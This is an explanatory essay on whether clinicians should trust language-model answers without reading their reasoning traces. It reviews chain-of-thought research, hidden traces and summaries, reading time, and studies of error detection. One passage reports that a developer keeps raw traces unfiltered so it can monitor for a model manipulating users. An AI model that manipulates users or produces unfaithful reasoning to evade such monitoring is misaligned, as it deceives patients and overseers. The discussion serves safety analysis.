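# Whether clinicians should be able to rely on a language model's answer without reviewing its reasoning

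## How a language model answers a clinical question

Doctors and nurses use large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to look up medical evidence, suggest diagnoses and summarize long patient records. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, and developers and researchers often present these steps as a way for clinicians to judge whether the answer is sound. Some people argue that nobody can expect clinicians to check a model's reasoning during a working day, so a model fit for clinical use must give answers that can be trusted without that check. Others argue that reasoning clinicians can inspect is a useful safeguard and, in some settings, a legal requirement. The value of reading the steps depends largely on where they come from and which version of them, if any, the clinician sees.

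### From prompt to answer

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as one that estimates the probability distribution over text. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token, a short word or a fragment of a longer one, that could come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The starting text, called the *prompt*, contains the user's question and anything the software adds to it, such as instructions, extracts from a patient's record or worked examples. Each prediction depends only on the text before it, so the early part of a reply can affect the later part, but not the reverse.

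Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often billions of them, so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this objective produces fluent writing but does not in itself guarantee that the writing is factually consistent or logically valid. A wrong dose can be as probable a continuation as the right one. False or invented content that a model presents as fact is usually called *hallucination*, such as a citation to a trial nobody ran or a penicillin allergy that appears nowhere in the patient's notes. The paper also names omissions and false reassurance as errors with serious consequences for patients, and these can occur in a reply that contains no hallucination.

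### One question, answered twice

In an invented case, a woman of 80 weighs 60 kg and has a serum level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, of 1.5 mg/dL. Her doctor wants to prescribe a drug whose label specifies a reduced dose when creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. The doctor needs to know whether this patient should get the reduced dose.

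A *direct answer*, one with no written steps before it, might simply read "Yes, use the reduced dose." That happens to be right.

With written steps, the model would first set out the Cockcroft–Gault formula, a standard way to estimate clearance:

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}} \times 0.85 \ \text{(for women)}$$

It would then fill in the numbers. The numerator is 60 × 60 = 3,600 and the denominator is 72 × 1.5 = 108, which gives 33.3. Multiplying by 0.85 gives 28.3 mL/min. That is below 30, so the answer is again yes.

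Suppose the model leaves out the factor for women. The estimate stays at 33.3, the answer becomes "No" and the patient gets the full dose. A direct answer shows the doctor only the word "No". If the model also shows its steps, a doctor who knows the formula and reads the line can catch the missing factor. A doctor could also catch it with a dosing calculator, without reading any reasoning.

### How models came to write out steps

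*Chain-of-thought prompting* means asking a model to write out its steps before it answers. Researchers first did this because it raised test scores. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt, each a maths problem followed by its solution in sentences and then its answer. The model then continued the pattern on new problems. The score of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

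Kojima and colleagues found that the worked examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and had the model write out its steps. They then fed the question and steps back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get a final answer. In this *zero-shot* setting, meaning without worked examples in the prompt, an OpenAI model of the time went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. But the gains were uneven. On a set of common-sense questions, the same phrase lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%, and Wei and colleagues saw little or no benefit on single-step sums.

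They also tested why the steps helped. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% on GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them. When it produced a row of dots instead of the steps, which gave it extra computation but no content, it scored 6.4%. When it wrote the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. These scores are very low and the model is long out of date, but a system that generates text from left to right would be expected to gain little from reasoning written after the answer.

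The idea that people might use the steps as a check had already appeared in a modest form in 2022, when Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought a window into the model's behaviour that could help people find where the reasoning went wrong. They said a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question, and elsewhere in the paper they described interpretability as a side effect. They read 50 chains that had led LaMDA to correct maths answers and found nearly all of them sound. However, they warned that on multiple-choice or two-way questions a model is much more likely to reach the right answer by a wrong path. The dosing question above is a two-way question, as are many others that come up on a ward.

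A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out reasoning steps before answering, whether or not the user asks for them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early one, o1. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training procedure makes the successful ones more likely. On a competition exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o.

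The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers began with an ordinary language model and a template that told it to write its reasoning between two markers and then its answer. For each question they sampled 16 attempts and gave each a reward $r_i$, which had two parts: one for a correct final answer and one for following the format. They then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

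$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the rest less probable. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all follow the format, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The reward did not depend on whether the steps were true, relevant or readable. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same kind of exam, and its written reasoning grew steadily longer, with frequent re-checks of earlier steps.

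That reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, the researchers trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples in a conversational style and added a reward for keeping to one language. They found that the language reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people prefer readable text. Because the researchers trained R1 to make its reasoning readable, a reader should not take that readability as a sign that the steps are correct.

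Developers of medical models use much the same method. They commonly train a model on worked clinical examples and then apply reinforcement learning, according to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Examples from medical experts are expensive, so many teams generate them with a stronger general model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. A medical model's reasoning may therefore imitate another model's, even if it reads like a physician's.

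### Three texts that can pass for reasoning

The *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. Because it comes first, it can influence the answer, but it may not be what researchers call faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. OpenAI tells developers to expect traces of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and the upper end of that range is longer than most journal articles.

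Some products display a *summary* of the trace instead of the trace itself. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page in its developer documentation, explains that a different model writes the summary and that the answering model never receives it. The summary therefore plays no part in producing the answer. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas, but it may still omit a detail that the answer depends on. In the dosing case, a summary might read "Estimated creatinine clearance and compared it with the threshold." That would be accurate, but the doctor could not tell from it whether the model had applied the factor for women.

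An *after-the-fact explanation* is text that the model writes after it has answered, for instance when a doctor asks "Why?" The model generates it from the question and the answer. Like a textbook justification, it can be correct and useful, but it cannot have contributed to the answer. The justification in a reasoning model's reply is similar, since the model writes it after the reasoning trace, which may already contain the conclusion.

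The largest American developers withhold the raw trace. When OpenAI released o1, it said it hid the trace to improve user experience, protect its competitive advantage and keep the option of monitoring the trace, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. The company argued that such monitoring requires a trace that has not been trained to comply with policy or please users, and it did not want to show that text directly to customers. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained its trace to be readable and showed it to users.

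The position in late 2026 is similar. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning to developers who build on its models, and it provides a summary only on request. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw trace, and its newer Claude models omit even the summary by default. Several of these models may also refuse if a user asks for their internal reasoning in the reply. Google's *Gemini thinking* (June 2026 version) describes optional summaries and no raw text for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. DeepSeek remains the exception, as its *Thinking Mode* documents a field that returns the chain of thought itself alongside the answer.

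These rules govern the programming interfaces that software companies use to build products on someone else's model. A clinician who uses such a product sees only what its maker chose to pass on, which may be a summary of the reasoning or just the answer. So with a product built on Claude or GPT, a clinician can review at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

It is also becoming harder to get an answer without written reasoning first. Anthropic does not let developers turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, although Claude may still skip it when a request is simple. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests for no reasoning. Neither the doctor nor the hospital's supplier can require these models to answer without reasoning first, but usually nobody outside the developer will read that reasoning in full.

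### What clinicians use the models for

*Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical models, uses "medical language model" to mean any model at the core of a clinical workflow, including general-purpose ones. The uses of these models differ a good deal in what a clinician could check an answer against.

Looking up evidence is the most favourable case. Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software first searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Sha and colleagues describe this as a way to ground answers in sources and reduce hallucinations. If the product links to the passages, a doctor can compare the answer with the source. Models also summarise patient records and draft clinical notes. A doctor can check these against the record, but rereading all of it takes up the time the summary was meant to save.

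Diagnosis support has no such document to check against. The model proposes conditions that would explain the findings, or tests that would tell them apart, and the correct answer may not be known for weeks. The case for readable reasoning is most appealing here. *Critique of impure reason* argues that if a model gives reasons for a recommendation, clinicians can work out why it differs from their own judgement. Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, raises the same difficulty but allows much less time, and false reassurance can leave a sick patient waiting.

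Ren and colleagues write that hospitals and developers increasingly deploy models for record summaries, documentation, conversations with patients and early decision support. Sha and colleagues stress that moving specialised medical models from research prototypes into routine practice remains difficult. These accounts can both be true, because a doctor can ask a general-purpose chatbot a question even if the hospital hasn't installed one. Many of these models do very well on medical licensing exams, but that is weak evidence of how well they work on a ward. Ren and colleagues built a test from real hospital data and found a pronounced gap between the models' exam results and their accuracy on actual clinical decisions.

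## What the argument says, premise by premise

A doctor who asks a model one plain question and acts on the reply depends on *zero-shot reliability*, which means the answer is good enough to act on without special prompting or anyone reviewing the reasoning. Researchers already use "zero-shot" in two narrower senses, and a model can satisfy both and still be useless on a ward.

### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

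Kojima and colleagues called a prompt zero-shot if it contained no worked examples, even if it made the model write out its steps. *AI in the Hot Seat*, which compared language models with cardiologists on emergency cases, uses the term the same way. Its prompts told the model to think step by step but gave no examples, because clinicians don't usually supply any when they question a model.

Other researchers call an answer zero-shot when the model writes no reasoning before it. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text. They compared a zero-shot prompt, which asked only for the final answer, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Kojima and colleagues would have called both prompts zero-shot. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*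 uses the word in both senses. None of its prompts contained examples, and in its "constrained zero-shot" condition the model also had to reply with a single letter from A to E.

A model that answers with only a letter may still have reasoned first. Wu and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, among other models, and it may write a trace even when the prompt asks only for the final answer.

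One premise is that a doctor on a ward needs to be able to use the first answer that comes back. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, with this in mind. They gave four models the records of 184 patients from an emergency intensive care unit in Shenzhen and asked for diagnoses. They put no examples in the prompt, partly to treat the models equally and partly because clinicians in such a unit expect tools to be "plug-and-play". The researchers assumed this expectation and did not survey clinicians about it. It also concerns only prompt engineering, which means wording and tuning a prompt, and not whether anyone reads the reasoning.

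The argument against relying on trace review depends only on this practical sense of zero-shot. A model could write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer and still meet the standard, as long as the doctor can safely use the answer without reading that reasoning.

### Writing, showing and reviewing the reasoning

A model can write out reasoning that is never shown to anyone, or that is shown but never read. Zheng and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of all four models, and their prompt also asked for a concise justification with the diagnosis. But they measured accuracy by extracting the diagnoses and comparing them with those agreed by three senior intensive care doctors, so neither the reasoning nor the justification was scored.

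Even when a developer offers summaries of a model's reasoning, some answers may come without one. *Beyond Accuracy*, an audit of two models that classified tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, found that Google's Gemini supplied a summary for every tweet, while OpenAI's o4-mini supplied one for only about two-thirds. No one could have checked the rest of o4-mini's answers by reading its reasoning.

*Trace review* means that a person reads the model's reasoning trace to decide whether to accept its answer. A hospital can skip trace review and still want its model to reason at length, if that improves the answers. Its doctors can also still judge the answers themselves. For example, a doctor can reject a dose that looks far too high for a frail woman of 80 without reading the trace.

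### The argument

1. A check protects patients only if someone performs it.
2. Nobody can expect clinicians to perform trace review as a routine part of their work.
3. Even when a clinician reads a trace, it is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.
4. Developers can make the answers themselves reliable, and can demonstrate that they have done so.

Therefore, models for clinical use should have zero-shot reliability.

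These premises come from different authors, many of whom were writing about image classifiers and risk scores before reasoning models existed. None of these authors defends the whole argument.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let $e$ be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, $r$ the share of those wrong answers whose trace a clinician reads, and $d$ the chance that the reader then spots the error. If there is no other check, the share of answers that are wrong and that the clinician acts on is

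$$e \times (1 - r \times d)$$

Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and clinicians read the trace for a quarter of the wrong ones and spot the error in 40% of those. They read 15 of these traces and catch 6 errors, so 54 get through. If the developer instead halves the error rate and nobody reads any traces, 30 get through. These figures are invented, but they illustrate what is in dispute. Premise 2 implies that the review rate $r$ is small, premise 3 that the detection rate $d$ is small, and premise 4 that developers can make the error rate $e$ small enough without clinicians' review.

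Only the traces of wrong answers count towards $r$ in the formula, which gives a defender of trace review grounds to object. A doctor who opens the trace only when an answer looks odd might read one trace in twenty overall but half the traces of wrong answers. Premise 2 is therefore much easier to defend against routine review than against selective review. But a persuasive trace can lead a doctor to dismiss a justified doubt, and then reading it does more harm than good.

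The conclusion does not follow from premises 1 to 3 without premise 4. If reading traces does not protect patients and the answers are unreliable, the sensible response is to keep the model away from important decisions or to use another check, such as a dosing calculator or a link to the source document.

### What would defeat each premise

Premise 1, that a check works only if someone performs it, is close to a truism, but that someone need not be the clinician. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-rays but performed much worse elsewhere. The model had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its high-risk intensive care patients. Amann and colleagues argue that explanation methods let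 developers find such faults before a tool reaches the clinic. If developers, auditors or monitoring software can do the same with reasoning traces, then readable traces protect patients even when no doctor reads them. Premise 1 would still be true, but it would no longer count against keeping traces readable.

Refuting the claim that clinicians cannot be expected to review traces would require a trial in which clinicians with ordinary workloads read the traces, caught more errors as a result and still had time for their patients. Several trials have measured parts of this. Amann and colleagues, who are on the other side of the debate, concede that doctors will rarely have time for an in-depth analysis of why they disagree with a system. They conclude that the system should therefore explain its output in pictures or plain language. For a language model, that explanation would probably be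 a summary of the trace, and the doctor would have to trust the summary.

Premise 3 would be false if readers were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the trace than with the answer alone. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that they are. It warns that traces may contain factual errors even when they draw on external medical knowledge, and that readers should not take them as faithful explanations of how the model decided. It adds that traces can create a false sense of reliability. But a trace can be useful without being faithful. In the kidney example, a reader can see that the factor for women is missing whether or not that line of the trace produced the answer.

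Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, similarly argued that the explanation techniques of the time were unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to those goals, and cautioned against requiring explainability. Their argument supports premise 3 only by analogy, because they wrote three years before OpenAI released o1, and a paragraph of clinical reasoning differs in kind from the output of those techniques. They also limited their claim to the methods available at the time.

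*Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* takes the opposing view. It holds that written reasoning lets clinicians scrutinise, understand and ultimately trust a model's recommendations, and calls this a prerequisite for safe use. Whether clinicians' scrutiny finds the errors is a separate question. Their trust is not a good measure of whether it does, since *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, reports that explanations may increase clinicians' trust, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

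Premise 4 contains two claims, that reliable answers are achievable and that developers can prove they have achieved them. Zheng and colleagues provide evidence against the first, at least for a hard task and for models released in 2025. Given the full clinical record, the best model, the critical care system Qiyuan, put the right diagnosis first in 64.1% of cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in 59.2%. With only the first 24 hours of data, no model did better than 68.5%. Qiyuan got the cause or organ system wrong in 42 of its 66 errors on the full record. The researchers concluded that accuracy below 70% rules out using these models as an independent diagnostic standard, and they recommended that physicians lead and models assist.

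Newer models may do better, so this result does not show that the standard cannot be met. Stronger evidence against premise 4 would be error rates that stop falling while they are still too high, or test scores that repeatedly fail to predict how a model performs in hospitals. Ren and colleagues found a gap between exam results and real clinical decisions, which suggests that test scores may be unreliable in this way.

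### Believing an answer that nobody can explain

Even if a model's answers are reliable, a doctor needs a reason to believe the next one. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a track record can provide that reason. They defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing a system's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff can justifiably believe a given dose is right because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

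They take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare a system's output with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result is an artefact of the model
- the record of successful and failed implementations
- the judgement of experts

They put most weight on expert judgement, because medicine depends on it so heavily.

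Durán and Jongsma object that transparency leads to a regress. Suppose that a second algorithm explains the first by displaying the variables that seem to drive its output. The user has no more insight into the second algorithm than into the first, and now has to decide whether to trust the second. Durán and Jongsma were not writing about language models, but their objection applies well to the summaries that Anthropic provides, since the doctor has to trust the second model as well as the first. The objection has less force against a raw trace, which at least contains the text that the model wrote before answering.

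Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma say their approach does not require transparency, but elsewhere call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Durán and Jongsma reply in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that reliabilism is a genuine alternative to transparency and does not involve opening up the algorithm. They also say that other indicators, such as measures of a system's uncertainty, could be added to their list.

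*From understanding to justifying*, which applies reliabilism to forensic evidence, explains that the theory tolerates occasional errors and even low predictive accuracy, provided the algorithm proves reliable overall. The paper does not say how many errors are too many for a dosing question.

Durán and Jongsma deny that a justified belief is enough to justify acting. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore support premise 4 only as it applies to believing the result, and they say that doctors should not follow recommendations blindly. This makes zero-shot reliability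 a more natural standard for a question of fact, such as whether a patient's creatinine clearance is below 30, than for a question about what to do.

### The potassium result

A hospital analyser reports a potassium level of 6.8 mmol/L, and the doctor starts treatment, because a level that high can stop the heart. The doctor does not ask how the instrument produced the number. Most people would call this good practice, so it is the most useful comparison for defenders of the argument.

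A doctor can rely on a laboratory analyser without checking it because laboratory staff do the checking. They run control samples with known concentrations and take the analyser out of service when the readings drift. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* cites an account by Ferrario and colleagues in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it with less monitoring and control of whatever makes it reliable. The doctor trusts the analyser in this sense, and can do so because the laboratory keeps monitoring it. A model with zero-shot reliability would similarly need someone other than the doctor to monitor it.

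The doctor still checks the result against the patient. If the patient is well and the potassium level was normal yesterday, the doctor may suspect that red cells burst in the sample tube and leaked potassium, and will send another sample. Durán and Jongsma ask for much the same with AI. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the input data and its quality, but they don't expect physicians to be programmers as well.

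Amann and colleagues also discuss laboratory tests, and distinguish between explaining how a system reaches its conclusions in general and explaining which factors mattered in a particular case. We can explain laboratory tests in general because we know the chemistry, but nobody can explain an individual result. Since AI tools can often offer explanations of individual cases, Amann and colleagues think that riskier uses will regularly require them. Language models are nearly the reverse of laboratory tests, because the trace looks like an explanation of the individual case, but we understand little about how the model reaches its conclusions in general. A doctor who knows that a model predicts tokens still knows very little about which of the patient's findings it will take into account.

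The main weakness of the comparison is that the analyser answers one fixed question, while a language model can be asked anything. A laboratory can test a potassium assay across the whole range of values it will meet and state its error, but a language model's error rate depends on the mix of questions it is asked. Qiyuan's 64.1% is an average over one unit's patients. It got all 17 cases of gastrointestinal bleeding right but only 17 of the 39 cases of sepsis. The researchers warn against reading much into such small groups, but a doctor with a septic patient would learn little from the average. Premise 4 is therefore far more plausible for a named task, such as adjusting doses for kidney function, than for any question a doctor might ask a chatbot.

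### The drug with an unknown mechanism

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for putting accuracy before explanation. He pointed out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, such as lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe to stabilise mood. *“Just” accuracy?* quotes him as saying that decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes his conclusion that where causal knowledge is fragmentary, the most important task is "careful empirical validation" of an intervention's practical merits.

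London also thought that good explanations could do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. A fluent reasoning trace could mislead in the same way, although London was not writing about traces. His argument supports the part of premise 4 that concerns testing. He would also restrict each system to the tasks on which testing has shown it to be accurate, and a general-purpose chatbot does not meet that condition.

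Véliz and colleagues make a similar comparison with aspirin and find two differences. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. An algorithm's workings also depend on the people who build it, while aspirin's are a fact of nature. The first difference applies to commercial language models even if they do not learn from each conversation, because their suppliers can replace them. Zheng and colleagues list unannounced model updates among the things they could not fully control.

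An algorithm can also become unreliable without changing. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that, when a scan is unclear, rightly favours a diagnosis of severe cancer for patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may send people for surgery they don't need. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, and not the indicators Durán and Jongsma propose, would reveal the overtreatment. This makes reliability harder to prove. It is also a reason to review the trace, because a doctor might question the use of the patient's address if the model had written it down.

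The evidence for a diagnostic model also differs from the evidence for a drug. A randomised trial of lithium shows that patients do better when they take it, whereas a model's accuracy on old records shows only that its answers match the recorded diagnoses. Patients may not benefit when doctors act on those answers. To meet the standard that the drug comparison implies, a developer would need a trial comparing care with and without the model. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that their results meet this standard, and they call for such trials.

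Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, gives a different reply to the lithium example. He argues that even reliable results would erode effective and respectful care if doctors could not explain their decisions to patients. He would allow opaque systems only for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose accuracy the doctor can confirm independently, as with a spellchecker. The need for reasons is most obvious when doctors withhold treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that disputes over ending treatment often arise because families do not know whether doctors think the treatment would fail or are rationing it. The paper accepts that greater accuracy might offset a lack of transparency, but considers unexplainable systems poorly suited to such decisions.

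This objection would stand even if the model never made a mistake, so none of the four premises answers it. But the objection does not by itself show that doctors should review the trace. A family wants to know why treatment would fail, and a trace that does not reflect how the model reached its answer cannot explain why the model gave that answer. Durán and Jongsma suggest that doctors should be able to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient, but need not be able to explain the algorithm. A doctor who understands the medicine can do that without the trace, but the model's answer alone is not enough, however reliable the model is.

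## Whether clinicians can check a model's reasoning

The premise that clinicians can't be expected to review a model's reasoning traces depends on how long a trace takes to read and how many errors clinicians find in it. Researchers have measured trace length directly. The evidence on finding errors is less direct, because in most trials clinicians saw a model's advice or a short explanation of it rather than the raw trace.

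### How long a trace takes to read

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. They told the model to reply with a single letter and kept the reasoning trace it wrote before answering. R1 answered 93 questions correctly. The traces averaged 3,648 characters for correct answers and 8,118 for wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but there were only seven wrong answers and their traces varied a lot in length, so the true ratio between the two averages could be well above or below two.

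At six characters per word, including the space, 8,118 characters is about 1,350 words. An adult who reads 240 words a minute, without stopping to look anything up, would need between five and six minutes to read that many words, and about two and a half minutes to read the average trace behind a correct answer.

Doctors have little time to read a model's reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model spent an average of 519 seconds (just under nine minutes) on each case. Reading one of R1's longer traces would take about two-thirds of that time. A British GP appointment usually lasts about ten minutes, and the doctor has to talk to and examine the patient in that time.

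R1's traces averaged just under 4,000 characters across all 100 questions. A doctor who asked ten such questions in a day and read every trace would spend close to half an hour reading. Exam questions are short and tidy, so a real patient's record may well produce longer traces. A trace of 20,000 tokens, which is within the range OpenAI gives, would take about an hour to read.

A defender of trace review can reply that nobody needs to read every trace. Moëll and colleagues suggest using length itself as a guide, because R1 was usually right when it wrote less than about 5,000 characters. The difficulty is that wrong answers were rare. If the lengths in each group followed a bell curve with the averages and spreads that they report, a cut-off at 5,000 characters would flag about 30 of the 100 answers, of which about five would be wrong. The doctor would have 30 long traces to read for a chance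 at five errors, and the other two errors would go through unflagged. (Real trace lengths are probably skewed, so these figures are rough.)

A cut-off that suits one model may also not suit another. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, R1's long chains of reasoning did not make it more accurate. It scored 86.4% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers have also tried giving clinicians a confidence signal to help them decide which answers to doubt.

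Some errors would be quick to find in a trace. One of the seven questions that R1 got wrong was about a three-week-old baby vomiting bile. R1's trace reached the correct option, abnormal migration of part of the pancreas, but the model then output the letter for a different option. Anyone who compared the two would have seen the mismatch in seconds. Moëll and colleagues conclude that clinicians should have both the reasoning and the answer, and this case supports them, although this kind of mismatch happened only once.

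Most errors can't be found just by reading the reasoning, as another of the seven shows. The question described a 68-year-old man with a suddenly blocked artery in his leg. R1 recognised the emergency, identified the man's irregular heartbeat as the likely source of the clot and chose surgery. The correct next step was heparin, which stops a clot from growing. Nothing in the trace shows that a step is missing, so the reader has to know that heparin comes first. A doctor who knows that can reject "surgery" from the answer alone.

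### Three kinds of checking

In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), Ashoo, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, distinguishes three things a doctor might check: whether the cited sources exist and contain what the model claims, whether the model interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows from all the evidence for the particular patient. The effort required rises steeply from the first check to the third.

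If a model recommends a blood thinner for an 80-year-old woman whose creatinine clearance is 28 mL/min and cites a trial, her doctor can follow the link and confirm within a minute or two that the trial exists and showed a benefit. Checking whether the result applies to her takes longer, because the doctor has to read the methods section to find out whether the trial excluded patients with a clearance below 30. If it did, the result is weak evidence for treating her.

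To check the conclusion, the doctor has to weigh this trial against others, then consider the patient's risk of falling, her other medicines and what she wants. The doctor hoped the model would do this work. Ashoo points out that a recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is genuine and every sentence is defensible. The doctor may have to rebuild the whole argument to find the fault, and Ashoo asks what the point of using the AI would then be.

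He overstates this a little, because checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than producing it. A doctor who had not thought of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, may recognise it as soon as a model names it, and a blood test can often confirm it. Arithmetic is also easy to check, as with the missing factor in the kidney example. Checking takes as much work as producing the answer when the fault is something the model left out, or when the question calls for a judgement that no single test or document can settle.

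The strongest argument for the opposing view is that written reasoning can help clinicians notice omissions. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, argues that written steps make a model's decisions easier to audit. It reports that clinical experts use traces to look for alternative diagnoses and to check that the model has not skipped an essential step, such as looking for reasons not to give a treatment. If a trace about a blood thinner never mentions kidney function, a doctor with a mental checklist can quickly notice the omission, which the answer alone would not reveal.

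But an answer can be right even when the reasoning given for it is flawed. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a survey of 142 trainee GPs, sorts hallucinations into right answers with flawed explanations, wrong answers with explanations that contradict the facts, and wrong answers with correct explanations. A doctor who judges the answer by its explanation will reject a right answer in the first case and accept a wrong one in the third.

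Right answers with bad reasoning may be common. Ferdinan and colleagues mention a medical model that reached 95% accuracy although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. If that means that 68 of every 100 cases contained faulty reasoning, at least 63 of those 68 still ended in the right answer. They take this as a reason why verifying traces is vital, but it's an equally good reason to expect false alarms. On that reading, a doctor who rejected every answer with a flaw in its trace would discard at least 12 right answers for each wrong one. The doctor would also have to spend time on each false alarm to work out that the answer was right.

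Checking sources is still worth doing. Ashoo cites a 2026 study that found support in the evidence for only 60% to 65% of medical assessments written by GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models. A doctor who opened the links would find plenty to object to. This check can be done without a reasoning trace, as long as the answer includes citations.

How much a clinician can check also depends on what the clinician already knows. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA* of 952,008 American clinicians who used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of their questions fell outside the clinician's own field, and the share was highest in emergency medicine. People look up what they do not know, so clinicians often consult the model on the questions where they are least able to judge its conclusion.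 The study did not assess whether the answers were right.

### How many errors clinicians catch

In September 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a study of whether junior clinicians in simulated encounters could find hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o had generated. Ashoo reports that the clinicians caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, and that 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

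The earlier illustration, with 60 wrong answers in every 1,000, assumed that readers who opened a trace would spot 40% of the errors. If they spotted 15.8% instead, clinicians would catch two or three of the 60 by reading the traces for a quarter of them, or nine or ten by reading all 60 traces. This is only a rough guide, since a hallucination does not always make the answer wrong and the 15.8% figure comes from clinicians who were not reading traces. Ashoo also cautions that the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

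The finding about stakes is more troubling for selective review. If doctors check only some answers, they need to look harder when a mistake could do more damage. These clinicians either did not look harder or did so without finding more mistakes.

Qazi and colleagues tested whether errors in a language model's suggestions mislead physicians trained to use AI, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers. According to their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from GPT-4o as well as ordinary reference works. Half the physicians had access to the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other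 half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

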